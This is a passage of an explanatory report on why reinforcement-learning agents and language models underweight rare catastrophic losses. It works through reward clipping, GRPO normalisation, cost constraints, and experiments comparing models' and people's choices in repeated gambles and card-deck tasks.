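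Training on the failures can change the agent itself. Greenberg and colleagues' driving agent learned to keep its distance this way. Uesato and colleagues also trained their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which cut the crash rate about 20-fold. The improvement came from more practice in the conditions that caused crashes and didn't require an estimate of how likely a crash was.

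In Frank and colleagues' network, accurately estimating the effect of link failures did not lead to a better design. A fixed rule built the network as a tree with no spare routes, so any broken link cut off some of the traffic and brought heavy penalties. Their algorithm learned how large these penalties were, while the rule kept building the same tree. An agent that compared the values of different networks could have used the estimate to justify a spare link, but Frank and colleagues evaluated only the one rule.

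## Training methods that clip or normalise rewards

An agent can sample a disaster many times and still underweight it if the training software shrinks the penalty before the agent learns from it. Some software clips every reward to a fixed range, and some normalises rewards by how much they vary. Engineers do this to keep training stable, but it can hide how bad a rare outcome is.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

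In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the first deep Q-network on seven Atari games, using the same settings for each. Because the games' scores differ greatly in scale, they used reward clipping, which replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. Clipping stops a single large reward from changing the network too much, but the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones, as Mnih and colleagues acknowledged, so it treats a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of 1.

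Take the earlier gamble that usually gains 1 point but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000. Its expected value is about −9. After clipping, it becomes

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−1) = +0.9998

When rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, a gamble between gaining 1 and losing any larger amount looks worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is below one half. More experience doesn't correct this error, and neither does importance sampling, which only gives a more accurate estimate of the expected clipped reward.

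A disaster that ends the game reduces the agent's return by more, because the agent also loses all later rewards. But clipping limits this loss too. If the agent can receive at most 1 per step and values each later step 1% less than the one before, its future rewards are worth at most 100 in total.

The better-known 2015 version of the deep Q-network also limited rewards to between −1 and 1, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes. Clipping is still in use; *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trained Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reported their results in ordinary game points. These scores would show the full size of a large loss only if it happened during testing.

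### Why the size of a loss cancels out

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, originally 64, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. The software then calculates

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. Training makes answers with a positive score A_i more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. An older method, PPO, compares each reward with the prediction of a second large network. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need to train that network.

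Suppose a group has n answers. All of them earn c except one, which earns c − L. The group's mean is c − L/n, so the bad answer is L(n − 1)/n below the mean and each of the others is L/n above it. The variance is the average of the squared distances from the mean:

[(L(n − 1)/n)² + (n − 1)(L/n)²] / n = L²(n − 1)/n²

The standard deviation is the square root of this, L√(n − 1)/n. The bad answer's score is therefore

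−[L(n − 1)/n] / [L√(n − 1)/n] = −√(n − 1)

Because the loss L cancels out, the bad answer in a group of eight gets a normalised score of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, whether the bad answer lost one point or a million.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, proved that no score can fall below −√(n − 1), even when the other rewards differ. They also showed that an extreme reward makes the scores of all the other answers nearly equal, so the model learns little about which of those was better. Their method limits the influence of extreme rewards further, which makes sense if those rewards are measurement errors, but it would treat a real disaster the same way.

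Some programs use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which changes the limit. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives the limit for that formula as (n − 1)/√n, or 2.47 for a group of eight. With either formula, the limit rises with the size of the group but does not depend on the size of the loss.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a failure count for more. If seven answers receive a reward of 1 and one receives 0, the failed answer scores −2.65 with the division and −0.875 without it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out this nearly threefold difference. With one bad answer in a group of eight, the division enlarges that answer's score if its reward is less than about 3 points below the others', and shrinks it if the gap is larger. The division therefore does little harm when every answer either passes or fails,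 but it causes problems when some failures are much worse than others.

### A shortcut with a rare disaster

Suppose a model attempts a task in groups of eight. In each group, four attempts take a safe route worth 0 points and four take a shortcut. Each shortcut gains 1 point, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance that it loses L points instead. The shortcut's expected value is 0.999 − 0.001L, which is negative once L exceeds 999.

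All four shortcuts succeed in 99.6% of groups. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so each shortcut scores +1 and each safe attempt scores −1. Nearly all of the remaining 0.4% of groups contain one loss. If L is very large, the failed shortcut scores −2.65 and the other seven attempts score +0.38 each. Three of those seven are also shortcuts, so the four shortcuts average −0.38. Over all groups, the average score of a shortcut is

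0.996 × 1 + 0.004 × (−0.38) ≈ +0.99

This is the lowest possible value, so the average update favours the shortcut for every L. The table compares this with a method that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide.

| Loss L | Expected value of the shortcut | Average score with division | Average score without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.9 | +0.99 | +0.45 |
| 10,000 | −9 | +0.99 | −4.5 |
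| 1,000,000 | −999 | +0.99 | −500 |

With the division, the average update would turn against the shortcut only if the loss happened in at least about a quarter of the attempts, however large it was.

As training continues, more attempts take the shortcut. When seven of the eight do so and all succeed, the only safe attempt scores −2.65. Passing up 1 point then lowers an attempt's score as much as losing a million points would. Once all eight take the shortcut, the model learns nothing about the safe route from a disaster, because the positive scores of the seven successful attempts exactly cancel the failed attempt's −2.65.

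The calculation assumes that nothing distinguishes the shortcuts that fail from those that succeed. If failures had warning signs, the model could learn to avoid the shortcuts that showed them.

No known experiment has tested this prediction with a rare and very large loss. Two experiments have tested parts of the mechanism.

### What experiments show about the division

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model responds to the size of a penalty. The model could answer a question or abstain, and its prompt specified a target accuracy p. A correct answer scored 1, an abstention scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −p/(1 − p). The penalty for a wrong answer was therefore 0.11 points at a target of 10% and 9 points at 90%. To maximise its average reward, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is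 above p.

When training used the division, the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the division cancelled out the size of the penalty. He and colleagues then removed the division and adjusted the rewards to keep training stable. The model then abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. When they restored the division, the difference between targets almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the division can hide how bad an outcome is. But wrong answers were common, so the experiment does not show what happens when the penalty is rare.

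Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that the division can also distort a model's estimates of probability. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so the best strategy was to state the true probability. In a simple simulation, a model trained with GRPO learned to state 1%, the lowest figure available, for every outcome with a true probability below 50%. A model trained without the division made accurate predictions. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

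Suppose, for example, that an outcome has a true probability of 10%, and half of the answers in a group say 10% while the other half say 1%. If the outcome happens, the rewards are −2.3 for saying 10% and −4.6 for saying 1%. If it doesn't happen, they are −0.11 and −0.01. The answers of 10% have a higher average reward because they do much better in the rare case. But the division converts both gaps into scores of +1 and −1, so the answers of 10% score −1 nine times out of ten. Training then favours 1% because it does better more often, even though it does much worse when the outcome happens.

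The outcomes in these experiments were not especially rare, and the models stated probabilities but did not act on them. Still, the result shows that a training method can make a model underestimate an uncommon outcome even when it appears in the training data at the correct frequency.

### Training without the division

The simplest solution is to subtract the group's mean and leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this in a variant called Dr. GRPO, though its reason was that the division changes how much each question influences training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the mean gives the same update as an older, unbiased method, apart from a constant factor, so only the division changes what the model learns to maximise. In the shortcut example, the average score without the division is half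 the shortcut's expected value, so it becomes negative when the expected value does.

Developers differ in how they normalise rewards. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reports that the large Chinese model Kimi K2 also used the mean reward as its baseline. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number instead of dividing by the standard deviation, because dividing could make rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 look as different as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

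*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) still divides by the standard deviation, which it keeps above a minimum value in one phase of training. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call GRPO the dominant method among those that don't use a second network. Some papers describe their training too generally to show whether they use this division. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, describes its reinforcement learning as established practice with no new algorithms.

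Removing the division can cause other problems. *GDPO* (2026) describes a small model trained to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. When training included the division, 76% of the model's outputs had the right format. Without it, none did, though its calls were about as accurate.

Very large penalties can also make training unstable. When He and colleagues removed the division and left the penalties at full size, how often the model abstained fluctuated sharply, even though the largest penalty was only about 9 points. They solved this by gradually shrinking all the rewards for high targets, which did not affect when the model should answer. In the shortcut example, a loss of 10,000 would give the failed attempt a score of about −8,750, compared with ordinary scores of +0.5 and −0.5. Many training programs limit the size of each update, which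 would again reduce the influence of the loss.

*TRiMS* (2026) compromises by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. According to *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), many versions of PPO also normalise scores over each batch, so the problem is not limited to GRPO. Normalising over a batch helps only if the batch is large enough to contain the loss. If half the attempts in a batch of 1,024 are shortcuts, the batch has a 60% chance of containing no loss, and the average update still favours the shortcut however large the loss L is. With batches ten times as large, a big enough loss would make the average update disfavour the shortcut.

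Agents trained with plain reinforcement learning can respond sensibly to a large loss that they sample often. Velez (2026), in *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk*, trained agents to cross a small grid beside a cliff without normalising rewards by group. Each step cost 1 point and a fall cost 30, and at every step wind had a 10% chance of pushing the agent towards the edge. The agents most often took a middle path, longer than the most dangerous route but shorter than the safest. Falls were common enough for the agents to learn from them, and Velez did not test whether a larger penalty made the agents more careful.

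### Safety limits and penalties for risky actions

Developers can also record harm as a separate cost and limit its average, using a rising and falling multiplier like the one described earlier. Girgis and de Schaetzen added such constraints to GRPO. They found that when costs and rewards were combined before normalising, changing the multiplier for one constraint also changed the weight of the reward and of every other constraint. Their method avoids this, and it kept agents closer to the cost limits in a simple grid, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

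In the shortcut example, suppose that a failed shortcut still earns its 1 point and that the software normalises the harm separately. A single harmful attempt then has a cost score of 2.65, however great the harm. The multiplier would need to reach about 660 to turn the average update against the shortcut. It has no upper bound and can keep rising, because the software compares the actual average cost, which includes the full size of L, with the cost limit. But a disaster that has never occurred in the samples cannot affect the multiplier.

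A limit on average cost can also permit rare disasters. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a policy that has zero cost in 95% of runs and a cost of L in the rest. Its average cost is 0.05L, so it meets the limit as long as 0.05L is below it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested standard methods that limit average cost and found, using conditional value at risk, that costs in the worst runs were often far above the limit.

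Another solution is to penalise the risky action whether or not harm follows. The human overseers in the Atari experiments did this when they penalised attempted catastrophes that they had blocked. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea in bandit problems. One of its training rewards depended on the true average payoff of the arm, or option, that the model chose, not the payoff the model received.

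For the shortcut with L = 10,000, this reward would be −9 for every shortcut and 0 for every safe attempt. In a group with four of each, every shortcut would score −1 and every safe attempt +1. The division does no harm here, because the penalty only needs to make the shortcut worse than the safe route. However, the designer has to know the risk in advance. *BCPPO* offers a partial alternative by penalising an action when several networks give different predictions of the harm it will cause. These differences can reveal that an action is poorly understood, but they don't measure the probability of a disaster.

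### How training changed choices in bandit problems

Researchers have also measured how reinforcement learning changes language models' choices in bandit problems. The payoffs were random but included no rare disasters, so these experiments tested how well models explore, not how they weight a large loss.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* studied Google's Gemma 2 models. Before training, the smallest model tried only 40% of the ten available buttons in 50 presses, and the larger ones tried 65%. They soon settled on the best button they had tried. Reinforcement learning improved the smallest model's payoffs and led it to try about half the buttons. Adding a bonus of 1 point for each untried button during training raised this to about 70%.

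Chen and colleagues trained a different model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on five-armed bandit problems and found that training made it greedier. They tested it in 64 runs of 300 rounds each. In the table, a greedy choice is one that takes the arm with the best average payoff so far. UCB is a standard algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average.

| Agent | Average payoff per round | Greedy choices | Runs that never chose the best arm after round 150 |
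|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 65% | 0 of 64 |
| Trained on the payoffs received | 1.01 | 92% | 3 of 64 |
| Trained on each arm's true average | 1.01 | 96% | 4 of 64 |
| Trained to copy UCB's choices | 1.05 | 97% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 95% | 3 of 64 |

Training raised the average payoff, but in a few runs the model stopped choosing the best arm. Of the three trained models in the table, the one with the highest average payoff also had the most failures of this kind. A developer who looked only at averages would have chosen that model. The counts are small, so the differences between the trained models could be due to chance.

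The model trained to copy UCB usually wrote out a formula that explains its failures. In UCB, the bonus for a neglected arm grows with each round, so the algorithm eventually tries that arm again. The bonus in the model's formula depended only on how often it had tried the arm, so it stopped changing once the model abandoned the arm. A few unlucky payoffs could therefore make the model abandon the best arm permanently, which is the hot stove effect.

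Chen and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so that step can't explain this greediness. They suggest that the model learned mostly from exploiting a known arm because the training data contained many rounds of it and few of exploring. The models' different starting points also partly reconcile the two studies. Gemma 2 ignored most of the buttons at first and learned to try more of them, while Qwen initially spread its choices widely and learned to concentrate them.

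Greedy models in these problems sometimes abandoned a good arm after a few bad results. They would usually stick with a bad arm that nearly always gives a gain but occasionally causes a huge loss, because most runs would end before the loss appeared.

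## Language models choosing repeatedly with feedback

When a language model plays a gamble repeatedly, its prompt can include the results of earlier rounds. Later training can't overwrite a loss recorded there, and no software reduces its size. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that two models still took a gamble with a rare loss more often than people did. In another 2025 experiment, five models avoided losing options better than people did. The two experiments used different models and gave them different feedback, and only one let the models reason before answering.

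### A rare loss and a rare gain

Horowitz and Plonsky had players choose 100 times between a sure 0 and the gamble from the earlier examples, which gains 1 point with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10. Nobody told the players the odds, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. The loss came up about ten times in a typical run, and the chance of never seeing it was about 1 in 38,000, so a failure to see the loss can't explain the choices.

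Horowitz and Plonsky tested two low-cost models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a chat format, the rounds formed one long conversation, while in a record format, each new prompt listed every past choice and both payoffs from each round. They ran 40 agents for each combination of model, format and task, and required one-character answers. They also recruited 110 people, each of whom played one of the four tasks.

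Another task reversed the payoffs, so the gamble lost 1 point with probability 0.9 and otherwise gained 10, for an average of +0.1. The table also shows how often players would gamble if they always chose the option that had the higher payoff in the previous round.

| Player | Took the gamble with a rare loss | Took the gamble with a rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, record | 74% | 16% |
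| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, record | 90% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |
| People | 71% | 28% |
| "Best last time" rule | 90% | 10% |

People and models mostly chose the worse option in both tasks, as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was. The models' choices were usually more extreme than people's. The mistake had little effect on the score, since taking the losing gamble 90% of the time loses about 9 points over 100 rounds.

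### After a loss

People and Gemini with the full record had almost the same averages, 71% and 74%, but their choices followed different patterns. The models rarely took the gamble in the round just after a loss, but had mostly returned to it one round later. The simple learner described earlier would need a learning rate of about 0.9 to return to the gamble after a single gain.

People showed the wavy pattern that Erev describes and were least sensitive to the loss three rounds after it. Surprise also made them switch, even when switching made little sense. After taking the sure 0, they chose the gamble next 48% of the time if they saw that it had gained 1 point, but 58% if they saw that it had lost 10, a pattern none of the models showed.

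Horowitz and Plonsky compared every choice with the "best last time" rule. A player who gambles often will match the rule often by chance, because the rule also recommends the gamble in 90% of rounds. Someone who gambled 71% of the time and ignored the last outcome would match it in

0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1 = 67%

of rounds. The next table gives this chance figure for each player in the rare-loss task.

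| Player | Choices that matched the rule | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, record | 81% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 94% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, record | 98% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 91% | 76% |
| People | 67% | 67% |

The rule describes the models' choices well but is almost no use for describing people's. The record format gave the models all the information they needed to calculate each option's average payoff, but they chose the option with the better average only 56% of the time.

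The models relied on the last outcome even when no outcome was rare. In one task, option A paid 6 or 0 and option B paid 9 or 0, with equal odds, and one paid exactly when the other didn't. B was better on average but came out ahead in only half of the rounds. In the chat format, both models always chose the option that had paid more in the previous round, so they chose B about half the time. People chose B 65% of the time. Gemini with the full record slowly improved and averaged 61%.

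GPT-4o mini's 49% gambling rate in the rare-gain task is also poor evidence that it weighted the gain nearly correctly, because 92% of its choices matched a different rule, which stays with an option after a positive payoff and switches after anything else. The sure option paid 0 and the gamble usually paid −1, so a player following this rule switches nearly every round and gambles about 53% of the time.

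It matters which rule an agent follows because the rules give different results when the stakes change. Suppose the loss grows from 10 points to 10,000. A player who compares average payoffs will stop gambling once the loss has appeared. A player who follows the "best last time" rule still gambles in 90% of rounds, because the choice depends only on which payoff was larger, not on the size of the difference. If the loss occurs in only 1 in 10,000 rounds, this player gambles in 99.99% of rounds, however long the record.

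In the record format, the losses were still in the prompt when the model chose. But Horowitz and Plonsky didn't ask the models how likely a loss was, so the models may have misjudged the probability, or they may have known it and not used it. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that a system that predicts the next word naturally favors recent information, since recent text is usually the most relevant. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* offers some indirect support. In the fifteenth round of a repeated game, a small program could read the opponent's first and last moves from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B more easily than the moves in between. That experiment didn't test whether the model relied on those moves, and it involved no gambles.

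### Card decks with rare and frequent penalties

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models and 120 people on a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, a standard psychological test in which players choose repeatedly from four decks of cards. Every card gives a reward, and some also carry a penalty. Players lose points over time on the two decks with high rewards, because of the penalties, and gain points on the two with lower rewards.

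The models' training data may have included descriptions of the original test, so Li and colleagues changed the payoffs and described the decks as treasure chests. One good deck and one bad deck each gave five small penalties in every ten choices, while the other two each gave one large penalty. The two good decks were worth the same in the long run. Players made 80 choices and saw only the result of the deck they chose. The models received a record of these results and wrote down their reasons before each choice.

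All five models scored significantly higher than people, and all except GPT-4o scored close to two standard bandit algorithms. The table shows what they chose in the last ten rounds.

| Player | Good deck, frequent small penalties | Good deck, rare large penalty | Either bad deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 4% |
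| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 3% |

The bad deck with one large penalty in ten choices most closely matches Horowitz and Plonsky's gamble. Four of the five models chose the two bad decks less than 5% of the time in total, so by the end they were not neglecting that penalty.

Their choices between the two good decks are harder to interpret. Claude strongly preferred the deck with the rare penalty, as underweighting would predict, but o4-mini preferred the one with frequent small penalties. The two decks were equally good, so neither preference lowered the expected winnings, and a model that happened to settle on one early had no reason to leave it. GPT-4o's preference did persist across 19 variations of the prompt and settings, so it was not an accident of wording.

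Li and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices, in which a gain of x points has a value of x^α and a loss of x points has a value of −λx^α. The parameter λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Its average was 1.10 for people, 0.72 for GPT-4o, and between 1.17 and 1.87 for the other four models.

α matters more than λ for large losses. α was about 0.32 for people and between 0.82 and 0.95 for the models. A loss ten times as large as a gain has λ × 10^α times the gain's effect, or about 2.3 times for people, 6.4 for GPT-4o and between 10 and 13 for the other models. GPT-4o therefore reacted more strongly to large losses than people did, even though its λ was lower than people's on average. The figure of 2.3 is rough because individual people's values varied widely.

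Another fitted number, A, measures how much of a deck's old value carries over to the next round. Li and colleagues call it a learning rate, but unlike the learning rate in the simple algorithm, a higher A means a longer memory. With the average values of A, an outcome keeps about 3% of its influence after ten rounds for people, 21% for GPT-4o and 88% for Gemini. GPT-4o and Gemini therefore appear to have used far more than the last outcome, although a model that simply kept choosing the same deck might also produce a high A.

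### Betting at known odds

Li and colleagues gave another 120 people and the same models the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players know the odds. A coin is in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points on the colour of that box. The split between colours ranges from 6–4 to 9–1.

The models bet on the more common colour almost always, and more consistently than people did. But people bet little at 6–4 and much more at 9–1, while most of the models hardly changed the size of their bets. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their points whatever the odds, and had the highest total scores. Gemini usually bet under 30% and scored below people.

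Betting 95% every time maximises the expected score, but that average can be high even when most players lose nearly everything. At 6–4, the bet multiplies a player's points by 1.95 with a probability of 60%, and by 0.05 with a probability of 40%. The average multiplier is 1.19, so two such bets raise the expected score by 42%. Yet 64% of players who make both bets end up with less than a tenth of their original points. High scores on this task are therefore poor evidence that a model would be careful when a loss would be catastrophic.

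Li and colleagues also conclude that the models treated unlikely events as even less likely than they are. If so, the models would tend to underweight rare losses, but the evidence is weak. The fitted formula that distorts the odds also gives the probability of choosing each colour, so a model that correctly always picks the more common colour will seem to have strongly distorted beliefs. Losses were also common in this task, where a player who picked the more common colour had a 10% to 40% chance of losing.

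### Why the two experiments disagree

The models were different, and GPT-4o mini may be unusually poor at this kind of choice. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested models on gambles with stated odds. GPT-4o mini accepted 53.6% of the gambles that were worse on average than the sure option, while five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, accepted between 0.2% and 10%. A model that chooses this badly when it is told the odds is unlikely to do well when it has to work them out.

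Model size probably affects the results too. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the Iowa task with the classic payoffs on small open models, including ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They describe these models as learning at a human-like pace, whereas Li and colleagues' larger models learned faster than people.

The models in the Iowa task could also reason before choosing. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured how well players gathered evidence separately from how well they used it. Players sampled four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and then had to identify the 90% button. In eight models, extended reasoning cut errors from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but errors from poor sampling by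 only 3.0. Given what GPT-5 had seen after 15 samples, the button it named had a 52% chance of being right without extended reasoning and an 80% chance with it.

Horowitz and Plonsky's models received all the evidence without having to search for it. Their difficulty was in using that evidence, which is the kind of problem reasoning helps with most. Reasoning about past outcomes would help much less with a disaster that had never been one of those outcomes.

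But a one-character answer doesn't always produce recency. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, also allowed no reasoning and saw nearly the opposite behaviour. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose 100 times between two planets, each of which gave either gold or nothing. At the least random settings, the models switched planets after only 1% to 10% of failures. When both planets had a 25% chance of gold, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of runs, while people divided their choices about evenly. The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.33.

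Differences in feedback may explain why Wang and colleagues' models were rigid and Horowitz and Plonsky's were very changeable. Wang and colleagues' models received only the result from the planet they visited, not what they would have got elsewhere. With full feedback, the last line of the prompt shows which option did better, and a model can choose that option next.

Partial feedback can also make a poor learner look competent, as it did with the simple learner that quit the losing gamble after one loss. In the Iowa task, a player who abandons a bad deck after its first large penalty will score well whether or not they weighed the penalty correctly.

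The Iowa instructions also included the hints that some chests were worse than others and that avoiding the worst ones was the way to win. Each deck had a set number of penalties in every ten choices, so a player who stayed with a deck would soon get its large penalty. The bad decks lost points overall while the good ones gained them, whereas Horowitz and Plonsky's gamble was only 0.1 points worse than its alternative.

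No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time. The simplest test would be to repeat Horowitz and Plonsky's task with the same models but let them reason before answering. If they then refused the gamble, the problem would be how they used the record. If they still took it, the experimenter could read their reasoning and check whether they had misjudged the odds.

### Do models copy human biases?

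Language models learn from human text, so they might underweight rare outcomes because people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show that models can copy human preferences even when doing so lowers their expected payoff. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that two invented currencies had equal value but that people preferred one of them. When choosing that currency didn't reduce the expected payoff, 37.5% of the agents favoured it. When choosing it halved the expected payoff, 17% still did.

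The models copied people even when the evidence was uninformative. When GPT-4o was told that people chose 28 units of one currency over 26 of the other, it always inferred that people preferred the first currency, though they may have preferred the larger amount.

Calling a preference a bias didn't stop the models from copying it either. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models abstracts of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.79 times as much as gains after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, 1.04 times as much after one that reported almost none, and 1.09 times as much with no abstract. In a related test with invented results, changing the stated sample size from 43 people to 10,583 made almost no difference.

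In these experiments, the prompt included the human behaviour, and the models chose based on descriptions of the options. Horowitz and Plonsky gave their models only the payoffs, so any copying had to come from training. If the models had copied people's sequences of choices, they should have shown the same wavy reaction to a loss and the same switching after surprises, but they showed neither. If they had copied loss aversion, they should have gambled *less*.

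A model could still have learned from research papers that people neglect rare events without learning how people behave from round to round, since most papers report averages. But knowing this general pattern wouldn't lead a model to avoid the gamble for one round after a loss and then return to it. The "best last time" rule predicts both this behaviour and the high average, so copying adds little to the explanation.

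### Models of 2026

No known study has repeated Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks with 2026 models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, but gave them finished lists of outcomes instead of repeated choices.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) is the closest test of recency in current models. It covered 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model chose between two tools for a routine job, such as sending invoices. A log gave each tool's results over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. The prompt also included the outcome of the previous run.

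The models switched to the worse tool only 0.4% of the time when the better tool had just failed by chance and the prompt contained an irrelevant note. This is very different from GPT-4o mini's behaviour. But the log already included counts of successes and failures, so the models didn't have to calculate an average from a long list of payoffs.

Many agents write lessons from their past runs and read them later. When the note was a lesson the same model had written after the chance failure, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. In those cases, the model followed advice based on one unlucky result despite the log, even though the lesson added no evidence.

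The effect was much larger when the log had no note that failures were independent. Without the note, a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken, so switching was not clearly wrong. Even with the note, the lesson raised the rate by about 4 percentage points. The Claude and GPT models showed little or no effect, while six others, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed a clear one. The overall rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1% when models got the same writing instruction after successes and failures and could say that nothing needed to change.

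Nakayashiki's models gave a chance failure too much influence, which is the opposite of neglecting a disaster. The failures were also common and easy to repair. A tool that works 9,999 times and then destroys the records would first give a model a long run of successes. Nakayashiki's experiment doesn't show whether a model would trust those successes over a log that mentioned the danger.

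## Language models reading a record of past outcomes

A language model sometimes relies on evidence that others gathered. Before choosing between two tools, for example, it may read a log of how each one performed for earlier users. In an experiment with such records, three leading reasoning models almost always chose the option with the better average outcome, while models built for conversation did much worse. But the experiment is weaker evidence about rare losses than it seems, because in most of its gambles a model that ignored the rare outcome would also have chosen correctly.

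Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik ran this experiment for *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, with 20 language models and 360 people. They used three pairs of gambles, each with a gain version and a loss version. The table shows the loss versions.

| Option A | Option B | Average loss, A | Average loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of losing 100 | 34% chance of losing 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of losing 5,000 | Lose 3,500 for sure | 4,000 | 3,500 |
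| 10% chance of losing 7 | 20% chance of losing 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

One format gave the odds, and the other listed 20 or 100 past outcomes for each option, which a program had drawn at random using the true odds. Each version of each pair had four sets of lists of each length.

Giving the model a list of past outcomes removes exploration from the problem. The model doesn't choose which option to try or when to stop, and it sees the same number of outcomes for each option, so the hot stove effect can't occur. The list can still misrepresent the true odds, but the experimenter knows exactly which outcomes it contains.

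### The weight of a 10% chance

Ge and colleagues summarised each model's choices with a version of prospect theory. It uses a standard formula, the probability-weighting function, to convert a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is 0.72, a 10% chance has a weight of

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.93)^(1/0.72) ≈ 0.16

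and when γ is 2, its weight is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81)^(1/2) ≈ 0.011

A γ below 1 therefore means that a model overweights small probabilities, and a γ above 1 means that it underweights them.

The fit also estimates three other numbers. One is an exponent, σ, which gives a payoff of x a value of x^σ. When σ is above 1, doubling a payoff more than doubles its value. The other two measure how consistently the model picks the option with the higher calculated value, one for gains and one for losses.

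### Reasoning and conversational models

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, mostly followed expected value. Conversational models followed it much less closely, and their choices often depended on which option came first or on whether the same numbers were gains or losses.

The table shows the results for the commercial models, with the three reasoning models first. The fourth column is the correlation between a model's choices from lists and the choices the fitted formula predicted. The last column comes from an alternative fit, which has a separate parameter for loss aversion and only one for consistency.

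| Chooser | γ, stated odds | γ, lists | Correlation, lists | γ, lists, alternative fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 2.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
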